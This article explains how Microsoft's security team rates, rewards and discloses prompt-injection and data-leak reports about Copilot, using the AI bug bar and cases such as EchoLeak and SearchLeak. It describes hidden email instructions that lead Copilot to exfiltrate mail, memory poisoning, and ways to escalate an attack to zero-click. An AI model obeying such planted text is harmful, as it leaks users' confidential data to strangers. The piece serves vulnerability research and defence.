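# How Microsoft rates, pays for and discloses prompt injection reports about its AI products

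## How Microsoft receives and judges a report about Copilot

The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) receives reports of security vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, judges them and coordinates the fixes. These products include Copilot, Microsoft's family of assistants built on large language models. Since October 2023, Microsoft has offered to pay outsiders who report flaws in its AI assistant, according to its *Copilot Bounty Program*.

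Many of these reports describe prompt injection, which means getting a language model to follow an attacker's instructions by putting them into the text it reads. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists the indirect form among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerability reports Microsoft receives. Such reports are hard to judge because customers also buy Copilot to read text and act on it. MSRC has to decide whether the finding is a vulnerability, how severe it is, whether it earns a bounty, and whether it gets a CVE number (a public identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue). These are separate decisions, so a finding that MSRC accepts as a vulnerability may not earn a bounty or get a CVE number.

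### Prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions into the chat to try to make the model break its rules. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in an email, a shared file or a web page, and they take effect when someone else asks the model to read it.

Suppose an employee asks Copilot to summarise her inbox, which contains a stranger's email about a conference. Below the visible message, the stranger has hidden an instruction to Copilot, in white text on a white background, to find a confidential message and pass on its contents. The employee doesn't see the instruction, but Copilot reads it and, if the attack works, carries it out while handling her request. The stranger doesn't need her password because Copilot already has permission to read her mail.

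The model cannot simply ignore the stranger's paragraph because the application combines the user's request and the outside text into one input. Developers have trained the model to follow instructions in ordinary language, and the paragraph is also in ordinary language. A conventional program can keep commands and data in separate channels, but the model receives both in one channel and has to infer from the wording and context which sentences to treat as instructions.

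Developers can use Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that marks or encodes outside text and adds a warning to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) that nothing in the marked text is an order. Microsoft also runs a classifier, Prompt Shields, that looks for known kinds of injection. Both make a successful attack less likely, but the model may still disregard the warning, and the classifier may miss a new phrasing. Microsoft calls guaranteed detection an open research challenge.

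A second difficulty, which matters more for rating, is that text in a document is supposed to influence the answer. If an email asks for a reply by Friday, a good summary mentions Friday. MSRC therefore cannot treat every influence from outside text as an attack, so Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact. The two impacts that Microsoft discusses at length are exfiltration, which means moving the victim's data to a place the attacker can read, and actions the user did not intend, such as sending colleagues a phishing link from the user's own account.

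Microsoft's repairs follow the same reasoning. When the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could send data out through an image address in Copilot's answer, Microsoft blocked that route. Trying to stop every injection that might use it would have been much less certain to work. A report that proves only that Copilot obeyed a hidden sentence is therefore incomplete, because MSRC will also want to know how this harmed the victim.

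### Consumer Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and customers' own agents

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for products with quite different access to data, and its rules for reports differ accordingly.

Consumer Copilot is the assistant people use with a personal Microsoft account. It runs in the browser, in Edge, in the Windows and mobile apps, and on WhatsApp and Telegram. This is the product with a standing bounty program, and Microsoft requires researchers to test it from a personal account.

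Microsoft 365 Copilot is the workplace version, which people use with a work or school account in Outlook, Word, Teams and the other Office applications. It can read any of an organisation's mail, files and chats that the user has permission to see, so the inbox attack described above could expose far more here. The standing bounty program does not cover it. The *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bounty Program* restricted awards to participants in one hacking event, from February 17 to March 18, 2026. Outside such events, a finding can still qualify under a broader policy from December 2025. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft will expand bug bounties*, that policy made critical vulnerabilities with a demonstrable impact on Microsoft's online services eligible for an award, even in products without their own bounty program.

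The third group consists of agents that customers build with their own instructions, data sources and tools. If a company gives its agent access to the supplier mailbox and lets it send email without approval, a hidden instruction in a supplier's message could do real damage, but the weakness lies in the customer's design. Microsoft excludes vulnerabilities in user-created agents from the Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty if they come from insecure design or implementation. The wording appears to allow reports of flaws in Microsoft's own platform that show up through a customer's agent, and someone reporting such a flaw would do well to show that a carefully built agent fails too.

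### From the portal to disclosure

Microsoft asks researchers to use a test account with "MSOBB" in its name where possible, so that its staff can recognise security research, and to avoid real customers' data. After a successful test, the researcher types "/id" into the chat to get the conversation ID, which identifies the exchange. During the 2026 event, researchers testing Microsoft 365 Copilot also pressed the "thumbs down" button under the answer and entered "MSRC report" and the ID in the feedback box.

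Researchers submit the report through the MSRC Researcher Portal, under the product category "Copilot, AI+ML, and LLMs". Microsoft asks for the conversation ID and a description of the attack vector, the path by which the attacker's text reaches the victim. In its instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft also asked how the researcher expected the system to behave. A researcher who cannot answer that will struggle to rebut the reply that Copilot is working by design, meaning that it does what Microsoft intends and crosses no security boundary. Reports of offensive or inaccurate answers go through the same portal under a different label, "AI derived harm", and earn no payment under these programs.

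Until recently, MSRC graded the quality of reports as high, medium or low. It did so because a report's quality heavily influences how long the assessment takes, according to Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*. Microsoft (2026), in *Introducing Complete and Not Complete report assessments across Microsoft bounty programs*, replaced the three grades with two for reports that arrive from October 20, 2026. A Complete report has clear steps to reproduce the issue, a reliable and minimal proof of concept, a technical analysis that reaches the root cause as far as possible, the affected platform and version, the conditions an attacker needs, and the impact. A report that lacks any of these is Not Complete. MSRC grades the first submission, although it may still ask for more information. The grade can change the size of an award, but it doesn't determine the severity of the finding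 or whether it is eligible for an award.

MSRC and the product's engineers then try to reproduce the behaviour. If they succeed, they rate it using the AI bug bar, Microsoft's published severity table for AI systems. Microsoft describes the table as guidelines for triage and also considers ease of exploitation, so the rating involves some judgement and a reporter cannot determine it from the table alone. Once the assessment is complete, the case moves to the status "develop" in the portal, according to the FAQ of Microsoft's Researcher Recognition Program.

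Microsoft usually fixes cloud products on its own servers, often with nothing for customers to install. A repair can therefore go unnoticed, even by the person who found the flaw.

In the meantime, Microsoft expects the finder to follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means withholding the details until the vendor has had time to repair the product. That period is typically 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*, which covers a Microsoft statement of May 27, 2026 criticizing the publication of six flaws before patches existed. Microsoft warns in its bounty FAQ that a submission outside the coordinated process may lose its award, and that the researcher may lose access to future programs. This gives MSRC's verdict extra weight, because a researcher who disputes it in public too early risks both penalties.

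### Reproducing an answer that changes

In ordinary software, the steps that trigger a bug usually work every time. A language model's output is partly random, so with the same email and the same request, it may follow the instructions hidden in the email one time and produce a harmless summary the next. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) lists this randomness among the factors that complicate classifying, reporting and fixing AI vulnerabilities.

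Suppose an injection has a 10% chance of working on each attempt, independent of the others. An engineer who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time (0.9 to the fifth power), and would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand people and expect about a hundred successes if they all ask Copilot to read it. A failure rate that makes a report unconvincing to an engineer may therefore be no obstacle to an attacker.

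Randomness is not the only reason an attack may fail when Microsoft tests it. The victim's other emails are also in the input, and a test account with four messages is not much like a working inbox. Microsoft also continually updates its Prompt Shields defences to recognise new techniques, so an attack could stop working between the report and the test without anyone having looked at the underlying weakness. The consumer program requires a finding to be reproducible on the latest version.

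The conversation ID partly addresses this, since it presumably lets Microsoft look at the exchange in which the attack worked, which is decent evidence that it happened once. The October 2026 standard requires more: a reliable proof of concept and enough evidence for Microsoft to reproduce the issue independently. The general list of requirements doesn't specify how often an attack on a language model must succeed to count as reliable, though Microsoft adds further evidence requirements by product area and vulnerability type.

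A researcher can make this easier by separating the random part of an attack from the fixed part. Copilot may follow the hidden paragraph on one run and ignore it on the next, but whether the application will load an image from a stranger's server doesn't vary, so an engineer can check it with a single test. A report that separately demonstrates this way for data to leave depends much less on how the model happens to respond, and it identifies something that Microsoft can block outright.

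### Four decisions that can come apart

Microsoft first decides whether the finding is a vulnerability, based on its security impact. It then rates the severity as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. The bounty depends on the terms of the particular program, and the CVE number depends on Microsoft's policy for public identifiers. The published rules treat these as separate decisions, so severity alone does not determine whether a report gets a fix, a bounty and a CVE number.

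Microsoft's list of submissions that typically earn nothing includes vulnerability patterns for which the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations", so a reporter can go unpaid for a correct report about a problem Microsoft is working on. The Microsoft 365 Copilot rules also excluded vulnerabilities that Microsoft addresses by changing the documentation but not the code. In both programs, Microsoft may publicly acknowledge a reporter whose finding does not qualify for an award but leads to a fix.

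Whether Microsoft pays for a Moderate flaw also depends on the product. The consumer program, which covers the personal assistant, pays for Moderate findings. The event for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which has access to company mail, paid only for Critical and Important ones.

Microsoft can pay for a report without assigning the flaw a CVE number, as it did in a 2026 case that concerned a Windows tool, not Copilot. iTnews' *Microsoft quietly fixes Windows troubleshooter privesc vulnerability* reports that Ben Wilson of the Australian security firm Tanto Security found that an ordinary user could take full control of a PC through the Get Help troubleshooter. He reported it on May 13. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on June 29, awarded him a US$8,000 bounty the next day and changed the faulty script around September 1. Wilson discovered the fix only when he went to record a demonstration for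 a talk. He had received no CVE number, so administrators had no identifier to check their systems against. Microsoft hosts the script itself, so the repair resembled a fix to a cloud service, as fixes to Copilot usually are.

When a complaint about MSRC says that Microsoft refused to pay for a report, that does not establish that Microsoft said the reported issue was not a vulnerability. Similarly, the lack of a CVE number is weak evidence that Microsoft thought little of a report.

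### Report volume in 2026

MSRC, which makes these decisions, processes thousands of reports a year from Microsoft engineers and outside researchers, its vice president of engineering, Tom Gallagher, wrote in Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* in April 2026. He added that AI can find more flaws, faster, than earlier methods. Microsoft had just been given early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding flaws. Gallagher announced more automation to check the quality and severity of findings, with human developers still involved.

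A month later, Microsoft published *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* alongside its monthly security updates. The note attributed several years of growth in report volume to better tools and wider participation as well as AI. It also addressed the worry that a team with too many reports might quietly raise its standards for what deserves a fix. Microsoft wrote that it was "not changing our bug bar" or its criteria for requiring a fix "at this time", and that it would keep evaluating. This is only indirect evidence about prompt injection, because the note referred to the bug bar in general and did not mention the AI table by name.

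The pressure has not eased since. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reported a notable increase in bounty submissions in the second half of the program's year, and iTnews' *Microsoft floats "risk cohorts" as patch load hits record size* reported that the monthly count of fixes passed 1,400 in October. The change Microsoft announced for reporters that month, the Complete standard, requires more from a report and leaves the severity assessment separate.

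Microsoft can change how it treats bugs of a given severity even if its bug bar stays the same. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, which drew on internal documents and a recording of a mid-May Microsoft meeting, reported that Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's document-sharing product, in April alone. Microsoft was concentrating on those two classes and planned to get to the moderate ones eventually. The documents did not mention low-severity bugs. Microsoft found the SharePoint bugs itself, so it may prioritise outside reports differently. But according to the May note, internal and external findings go through the same prioritisation. If so, a Copilot flaw rated Moderate can wait much longer for a fix without its rating changing.

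## How the severity table rates prompt injection

MSRC rates a prompt injection mainly by what the attacker gained and whether the victim had to do anything for the attack to work. Microsoft lists the ratings in the AI bug bar under "inference manipulation", its term for changing a model's answer to a request without changing the model. Injected instructions count as prompt injection there only if they make the model generate unintended output with a specific security impact.

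### The ratings in the table

| What the attacker can do | What the victim has to do | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltrate another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Nothing | Critical |
| Exfiltrate another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf | Click at least once, or interact in some other way | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the output | Not specified | No severity rating ("content-related issue") |

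In the inbox example, if Copilot's answer sends a confidential message to the stranger without the employee doing anything further, the flaw is Critical. If Copilot shows her a link and the message is sent only when she clicks it, the flaw is Important. If the instruction only makes Copilot praise the stranger's conference, the flaw gets no security rating, because Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately under its responsible AI principles.

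The table has no Moderate or Low rating for prompt injection, so a finding that falls just short of Important gets no security rating. The meaning of "privileged action" therefore matters a lot, but Microsoft doesn't define it there. Sending an email from the victim's account presumably counts, since the attacker has no permission to do that. Whether adding an entry to the victim's calendar counts is less clear. A reporter with a case like this could strengthen it by showing which permission Copilot used and that the attacker lacked it.

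Ease of exploitation also affects the rating, but the table has no scale for it. An injection that works once in fifty attempts, or only if the attacker knows the title of a confidential file, could presumably get a lower rating than it would on impact alone. This may be how an injection comes to be rated Moderate, a rating the consumer bounty program pays for.

Microsoft uses the same ratings for input perturbation as for prompt injection. In input perturbation, an attacker alters a valid input, such as an image, to make the model produce a wrong output. MSRC can therefore rate the harm from a doctored image without first deciding whether the image contained an instruction or just caused an error.

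### How the wording changed after 2023

Microsoft had guidance on rating AI flaws before it released Copilot. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the company's older bug bar for triaging machine learning security issues. MSRC published its own table on August 8, 2023, with the post *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*.

In that first edition, Microsoft called the attack "command injection". It said it avoided the more familiar name, "prompt injection", because getting text into a prompt isn't a vulnerability unless the text substantially changes the model's behaviour, for example by instructing it to perform a completely different task. Adding irrelevant information to a prompt didn't qualify. Microsoft also wanted to include commands that weren't text, such as specially crafted images.

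Microsoft assigned a prompt injection a higher severity if the product showed the manipulated answer directly to other users or used it to make decisions that affected them. If only the attacker saw the answer, the finding was out of scope.

The later table uses the name "prompt injection" and has a narrower test. To get a security rating, the attacker must obtain another user's data or do something with that user's permissions. Showing that user a manipulated answer is no longer enough. This test is easier to apply, since engineers can check whether data left the system much more easily than they can judge whether a model's behaviour changed "substantially". However, harm done purely by a false answer now has no obvious place among the security ratings.

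Andrew Paverd, a principal research manager at Microsoft who is listed as an author of the 2023 post, had described much the same approach in *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty*, a July 2024 episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. He said that the AI bug bar calls for looking at the effect of a prompt injection, and that Microsoft would immediately address one that could harm other users. If the injection only made the AI behave slightly differently, he said, the first question was whether it would meet the bar for the bounty program. He called exfiltrating private data one of the more interesting uses of an injection, and said researchers had found some very clever ways of doing it.

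The 2023 edition also added a category called model manipulation, for attacks that tamper with a model during training, for example by poisoning its training data. In the revised table, Microsoft rated such tampering Critical if the model's output reached other users or affected decisions about them, and Low if it affected only the attacker. Prompt injection doesn't change the training data or the model's weights, so this category doesn't apply to injection reports, even when the injected text has lasting effects.

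### EchoLeak and the meaning of "zero-click"

Microsoft gives "zero click" as its example of an attack with no user interaction. The term usually means that the attacker doesn't have to get the victim to do anything, such as click a link. It needs some interpretation for an assistant that works only when someone asks it a question, because the question itself could count as interaction.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft disclosed in June 2025, is the best-known example. Researchers at Aim Labs, then part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data by emailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question it seemed relevant to. Copilot then retrieved the email along with other material, followed the instructions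 in it and passed sensitive information to the attacker. Anything in Copilot's context was at risk, including the chat history and any emails, files or Teams messages it had retrieved.

The victim had to ask Copilot a question before it would read the email, but Ravia calls the attack zero-click because it didn't rely on any specific behaviour by the victim. The researchers had written the email so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on various topics, and an employee who used Copilot for her ordinary work would sooner or later ask a suitable one.

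The CVE record that Microsoft filed, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, also lists user interaction as "none". Sophos' *June Patch Tuesday digs into 67 bugs* reported that Microsoft's advisory rated the flaw Critical. The AI bug bar prescribes that rating for exfiltration without user interaction, which describes this flaw if asking Copilot an ordinary question doesn't count as interaction.

Microsoft also labelled exploitation "less likely", according to exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the advisory's text. That label evidently didn't lower the severity rating, so ease of exploitation, which can affect the rating, must mean something different from the chance that anyone will try to exploit the flaw.

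The successive versions of the researchers' attack also show how much the rating depends on what the victim has to do. In the first, Copilot displayed a link that sent the data out when the victim clicked it. In another, the victim had to accept an invitation to a website that the attacker controlled. The last version needed no special action. Going by the table, the earlier versions would be Important and the last one Critical, although all of them used an injected email to get at the same data. They differed in how the data left, which depended on the web application around the model. A researcher who has a working injection and an Important rating may therefore gain more from studying how Copilot displays its answers than from improving the injection.

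Some cases fall between a click and ordinary use. Ravia contrasts EchoLeak with earlier attacks in which the user explicitly pointed a chatbot to a malicious resource. For example, an attack might require the victim to open a stranger's file and ask Copilot to summarise it. Asking for a summary is ordinary use, but the victim might never have opened the file if the stranger hadn't sent a persuasive note with it.

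Microsoft's severity table for Windows covers user interaction in more detail than its AI bug bar does. Microsoft treats clicking a link, previewing an email and opening a file without a warning as normal, simple actions. "Extensive" interaction includes actions such as typing in a web address or clicking through one or more decision dialogs. Even extensive interaction reduces the severity only in certain circumstances, and Microsoft says explicitly that it doesn't always lower the rating by one level. On paper, the AI bug bar lowers ratings more readily, since a single required click takes a leak from Critical down to Important.

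Whether or not MSRC applies the Windows definitions when it rates Copilot, a reporter can help by listing everything the victim does and separating what she would have done anyway from what the attacker had to persuade her to do.

### SearchLeak and the click that didn't lower the rating

SearchLeak, an attack that Microsoft disclosed in June 2026, needed a click from the victim. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that it could steal data through the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to The Next Web, after the victim clicked one link on a genuine microsoft.com domain, the attacker could take emails, calendar entries and indexed files. The victim did not have to type a prompt, enter a password or click again.

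Microsoft's AI bug bar rates exfiltration that takes one click as Important. But Microsoft's June 4 advisory on SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw Critical and lists user interaction as required. Press reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak its highest severity are therefore correct, and the rating departs from the published table.

TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported a rating of "10/10 critical", which the advisory doesn't support. Critical is the highest of the four levels on MSRC's severity scale, but Microsoft scored the flaw 6.5 on CVSS, a separate formula that runs from 0 to 10.

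The Critical rating may reflect how easy the attack was to carry out, which would be a sensible reason to disregard the one click it required. A link to a real Microsoft address is easy to send and looks trustworthy, and The Next Web notes that anti-phishing and URL filtering tools were unlikely to flag it. Microsoft also recorded the attack's complexity as low.

Ease of exploitation may explain why MSRC raised SearchLeak to Critical, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft gave the same rating to another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-24299. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists that flaw as a command injection that discloses information, with user interaction required and high attack complexity. Its CVSS score was only 5.3.

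MSRC may have used another of its tables. When Microsoft introduced the AI bug bar, it wrote that its existing vulnerability categories automatically apply to AI systems too. Its separate severity table for online services, which is based partly on how sensitive the data is, might rate a leak of company mail as more severe. The Windows table wouldn't produce the rating MSRC gave, even though it treats clicks more leniently, because its client and server sections rate targeted leaks of information no higher than Important.

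The advisories themselves don't establish which table MSRC used. For example, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) refers to the company's general rating system for security updates alongside its Critical rating, but doesn't mention the AI bug bar.

Sources disagree about CVE-2026-26136, another command injection that leaks information, this time in consumer Copilot. STAR Labs' *Microsoft Copilot* (2026) lists it as Critical, with no user interaction and a CVSS score of 7.5. Exploit Intel's *Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* lists it with user interaction required and a score of 6.5. Microsoft's own assessment was probably the one with interaction, because STAR Labs also gives a "temporal" score of 5.7, which adjusts the base score for factors such as whether a fix exists. Microsoft gave SearchLeak the same temporal score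 with a base score of 6.5, whereas its advisory for CVE-2026-26164 pairs a base score of 7.5 with a temporal score of 6.5.

The same disagreement arose over SearchLeak. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* reported a score of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Checking whether a rating follows the table therefore requires Microsoft's own vector, the line of codes that records how an attack works, because a third-party page may show someone else's.

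| Flaw | User interaction | Rating in the AI bug bar | Microsoft's severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | None | Critical | Critical |
| CVE-2026-26164 | None | Critical | Critical |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Required | Important | Critical |
| CVE-2026-26136 | Probably required | Probably Important | Critical |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Required | Important | Critical |

The comparison assumes that all five were prompt injections. Microsoft describes the 2026 flaws in general terms for injection that also cover conventional software bugs. Still, it uses the same wording for CVE-2026-24299 and CVE-2026-26136 as for SearchLeak, which did involve prompt injection.

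Clicks may still matter, because these flaws all received a CVE number, and a leak that Microsoft rated Important and fixed on its own servers might never have received one. Microsoft does use the lower rating for some Copilot leaks. Another STAR Labs entry, also from March 2026, lists an M365 Copilot information disclosure flaw rated Important, and the affected products include Word for iOS, which customers have to update themselves.

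If MSRC rates a one-click attack Important, the researcher can reasonably cite SearchLeak and ask why the new attack is considered less severe. But the published table supports the Important rating, and Microsoft reserves the right to change its classifications at any time.

### False answers, poisoned memories and attacks on oneself

The ratings work best when an attack ends in a leak or an unauthorised action. Some harmful attacks end in neither.

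Suppose an employee has a genuine invoice from a supplier in her mailbox. An attacker's email makes Copilot give the attacker's account number when she asks where to send the payment, and she pays the attacker. No data has left the company, and Copilot hasn't acted on her behalf, since she made the payment herself. Read literally, the AI bug bar treats this as influence on the output and gives it no security rating, even though it may cost the company far more than a leaked email.

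The 2023 wording was more favorable to this report, because Copilot showed the manipulated answer to another user, who based a decision on it. The Windows table has a similar entry under spoofing, which Microsoft rates Important if an attacker can imitate a part of the interface that users must rely on to make a trust decision. Users make a trust decision when they act because they believe information comes from a particular source, as the employee did. The analogy is imperfect because the Windows examples involve fakes, such as a false address bar, whereas here the interface is genuine but its contents are wrong.

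Microsoft could also fairly object that criminals already send emails with false account numbers, and that an assistant that accurately summarises a fraudulent email has arguably done its job. The report would be much stronger if the attacker's email made Copilot misstate the contents of the supplier's genuine invoice, or cite that invoice as the source of the false number. Copilot would then have misled the employee about a message the attacker couldn't alter.

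Some assistants save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations, and an injection can poison this memory. Suppose an injection adds a note on Monday, and on Thursday the note makes Copilot send a confidential file to the attacker while answering an unrelated question. The delay doesn't affect the rating under the AI bug bar. The flaw should be Critical, because the attack ends in exfiltration and the EchoLeak rating suggests that Thursday's question would count as ordinary use. If the victim had to click a link on Monday to let the note in, the flaw would be rated Important under the table, even though the leak on Thursday needed no click.

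The rating is less clear when a researcher shows only that the note can be planted in memory. Under the AI bug bar, this looks like influence on future output. On Windows, a permanent or persistent change to user data in a common or default scenario is rated Important in its own right, while a temporary change that disappears on restart is rated Low. The AI bug bar doesn't make this distinction for prompt injection. Microsoft has treated at least one injection into Copilot as a form of tampering, publishing CVE-2026-42895 as a command injection that allowed an attacker to tamper over a network. A researcher reporting a poisoned memory could cite that CVE, but it would be safer to continue the demonstration until the note causes a leak or an action.

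The 2023 edition put injections that affect only their author out of scope, and the later wording gives them no security rating either. If a user persuades Copilot to break its rules in his own chat and nobody else sees the result, he has not obtained another user's data or acted on another user's behalf. In 2023, Microsoft encouraged researchers to send such findings to the product's own feedback channel, as they would with other non-security bugs.

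The author should check, however, that the prompt affects only his own chat. If the same text works when Copilot reads it in a shared document, he has an indirect injection and can demonstrate it with two test accounts. If the prompt lets him run code on Microsoft's servers or read another customer's files, the older severity categories should apply.

### When a flaw combines with by-design behaviour

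EchoLeak and SearchLeak each chained several weaknesses together. Ravia describes three distinct vulnerabilities in the main EchoLeak attack. The Varonis account of SearchLeak, which the Cloud Security Alliance published, lists three weaknesses, each of which made the next possible. Chains like these can also pass through features that work as Microsoft intended. For example, Copilot has to read mail to answer questions about it, and a browser has to load images to display them.

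Microsoft has a written rule for Windows that if an attacker can combine a vulnerability with by-design behaviour to achieve something in a more serious class, it rates the vulnerability in that class. In Microsoft's example, a flaw gives an attacker extra privileges and, combined with an intended feature, lets the attacker run code remotely, so Microsoft rates the flaw as remote code execution.

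The AI bug bar contains no such rule, but for a complete prompt injection attack, rating the resulting impact gives much the same result. An injection that can only change Copilot's wording gets no severity rating, but the same injection combined with a feature that sends data to an outside server is exfiltration. Microsoft's treatment of the two chains is consistent with this, since EchoLeak and SearchLeak each received one CVE number and a Critical rating.

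The lack of a rule matters more to someone who has found only part of a chain. Suppose one researcher reports that a link can put an attacker's instructions into Copilot, but can't get any data out. A second researcher later finds a way to extract data and reports the whole attack. The second report is rated Critical or Important. The first showed only influence on the output, and nothing in the AI bug bar requires MSRC to rate it again. Under the Windows rule, the first researcher could at least argue that the rating should reflect what the flaw makes possible when combined with by-design behaviour. That argument would be weaker if the missing piece were a separate vulnerability, because the rule covers only by-design behaviour.

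Extending the Windows rule to Copilot wouldn't settle every dispute of this kind, because the rule can only raise the rating of an existing vulnerability. If MSRC regards both Copilot's use of text from an email and its display of outside images as by design, the rule wouldn't make the combination a vulnerability. The AI bug bar is potentially more favourable to researchers because it starts from the harm. A researcher who can show another user's data arriving on an outside server has a case for a rating even if every component worked as its developers intended.

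## How the severity table rates leaked prompts, training data and user inputs

An attacker may be able to learn protected information by asking the model questions in his own chat, without planting instructions in something the victim's assistant will read. Microsoft calls this inferential information disclosure. It covers what someone can learn, by using the model, about its training data, its architecture and weights (the numbers it acquired in training), or the text that other people have given it. The rating depends mainly on how sensitive that information is. The victim's actions, which matter a lot in rating prompt injection, don't affect the rating here.

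### The four data classes

Microsoft measures sensitivity using the data classes in its severity table for online services. It published that table in 2023, before releasing the AI bug bar later that year. Its Microsoft 365 bounty program was the first to use the classes.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highly Confidential | The most critical business data, whose disclosure would do significant harm | Payment data |
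| Confidential | Sensitive business data, whose disclosure would do moderate harm | Confidential source code |
| General | Business data that is not for the public | A zip code with no link to an individual |
| Public | Data for the public | Open source code |

The top two classes concern business harm to the company or to its shareholders, partners or customers. The Highly Confidential class also includes customer data and software tokens, which grant access much as a password does. Some of Microsoft's other examples are surprising, such as real-time location data, which is only General although a named person's whereabouts can be very sensitive. Microsoft calls the classes general guidelines and allows case-by-case exceptions, so a researcher who disagrees with an example can still argue from the harm a leak would do.

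### What an attacker can learn from a model

The AI bug bar gives Highly Confidential and Confidential data the same rating in every row, so they share a column here.

| Attack | Example of what the attacker learns | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | That a particular patient's record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
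| Attribute inference | The salary of an employee whose name and job title he already knew | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | The text of a letter in the training data | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Property inference | What share of the training records came from people with a certain illness | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Model stealing | Enough about the model to build a working copy | Critical | Important | Low |
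| Input extraction | What another user typed into the chat | Important | Low | Low |

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record confirms that it was used to train a model. Microsoft rates this Moderate at most, one level below attribute inference, but it can reveal a diagnosis. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such attacks, gives the example of a model trained on the records of patients with an infectious disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person was infected. A researcher with a case like this could reasonably ask MSRC to treat it as attribute inference.

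In property inference, an attacker learns about the training data as a whole. One of the survey's examples is a malware detector, where an attacker may benefit from learning about the testing environment that produced the training data. Reconstruction goes further than membership or attribute inference because the attacker recovers a record he didn't have. The 2019 guidance by Marshall and colleagues described someone recovering the data behind a facial recognition system using only names and the ability to query it.

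Model stealing is the only attack in this category that can be Critical. Microsoft doesn't explain why, but a stolen model can make other attacks easier. Marshall and colleagues pointed out that someone with a copy of a spam or malware filter can work out offline how to get past the original. According to Salem and colleagues, a copy can also give an attacker the direct access to a model's internals that some inference attacks need. If the weights are already public, an attacker gains little by stealing a copy, and Microsoft rates the attack Low.

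The input extraction row is probably the most useful of these for someone testing Copilot, because the sensitivity of a leaked chat message is often clear from the message itself. An outsider rarely knows what was in the training data or how Microsoft classified it. In its consumer bounty rules, Microsoft also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model directly to OpenAI, so some findings about training data or weights may not go to Microsoft.

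### How confident the attacker has to be

All of these ratings apply only if an attacker can reach a "sufficient level of confidence/accuracy", for which Microsoft gives no figure. The survey by Salem and colleagues offers a way to think about such a figure. Andrew Paverd, who worked on the AI bug bar, co-wrote the survey.

The survey compares the attacker's success with what he could have achieved without the model. Suppose 90% of the employees in a training set work full time. An attacker who always guesses "full time" is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing from the model. The survey therefore uses a measure called advantage, which is the success rate minus the baseline, divided by one minus the baseline. If access to the model raises the attacker's success from 90% to 92%, his advantage is 0.02/0.10, or 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it raises his success to 99%, his advantage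 is 0.9.

Average accuracy can also hide a serious leak. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 records, half of which were in the training data. His attack determines with certainty whether 100 of them were included and guesses at random on the rest. He'll be right about 50.5% of the time overall, which is barely better than chance, even though he is certain about 100 people. Salem and colleagues mention a proposal to count an attack as successful if it works reliably on even a small number of cases. Microsoft's wording allows this reading, though a researcher relying on it would have to show how the attacker knows which 100 answers to trust.

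A language model may also make things up. If Copilot produces something that looks like a stranger's message, it could be a real leak or an invention, and a screenshot won't show which. Researchers who study memorisation put a random secret into the training data and check whether the model reproduces it. A bounty hunter can test for input extraction in a similar way, by typing a random string into one test account and trying to recover it from another. A single random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a four-digit number, and a match with a longer string is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

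### The same extraction with Confidential and Public data

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes Copilot repeat, in her chat, part of what another user has typed in his. If he had pasted in his employer's confidential source code, the data is Confidential and the flaw is Important. The same technique would expose only Public data, and the flaw would be Low, if he had pasted in code from an open source project. Only the first finding would be severe enough for the consumer bounty program, and Microsoft would probably fix it sooner, because it says in the online services table that it always prioritises Important and Critical issues.

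A researcher usually can't choose what leaks, and she shouldn't go looking for real users' secrets. If she follows the rules and extracts a harmless test message, a literal reading of the AI bug bar might classify the data as Public, which would be a poor way to rate the flaw. The online services table bases severity on the data that "could be accessed", which suggests that MSRC should consider what the same technique would get from an ordinary user. The AI bug bar refers only to the classification of the inputs, so her report should make this argument explicitly.

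Microsoft presumably means to consider what an input contains, as well as the fact that a user typed it. If everything typed into Copilot were customer data, and therefore Highly Confidential whatever it contained, the Low rating for General and Public inputs would hardly ever apply. Even if she argued for that reading, the source code's rating wouldn't change, because the top two classes both lead to Important.

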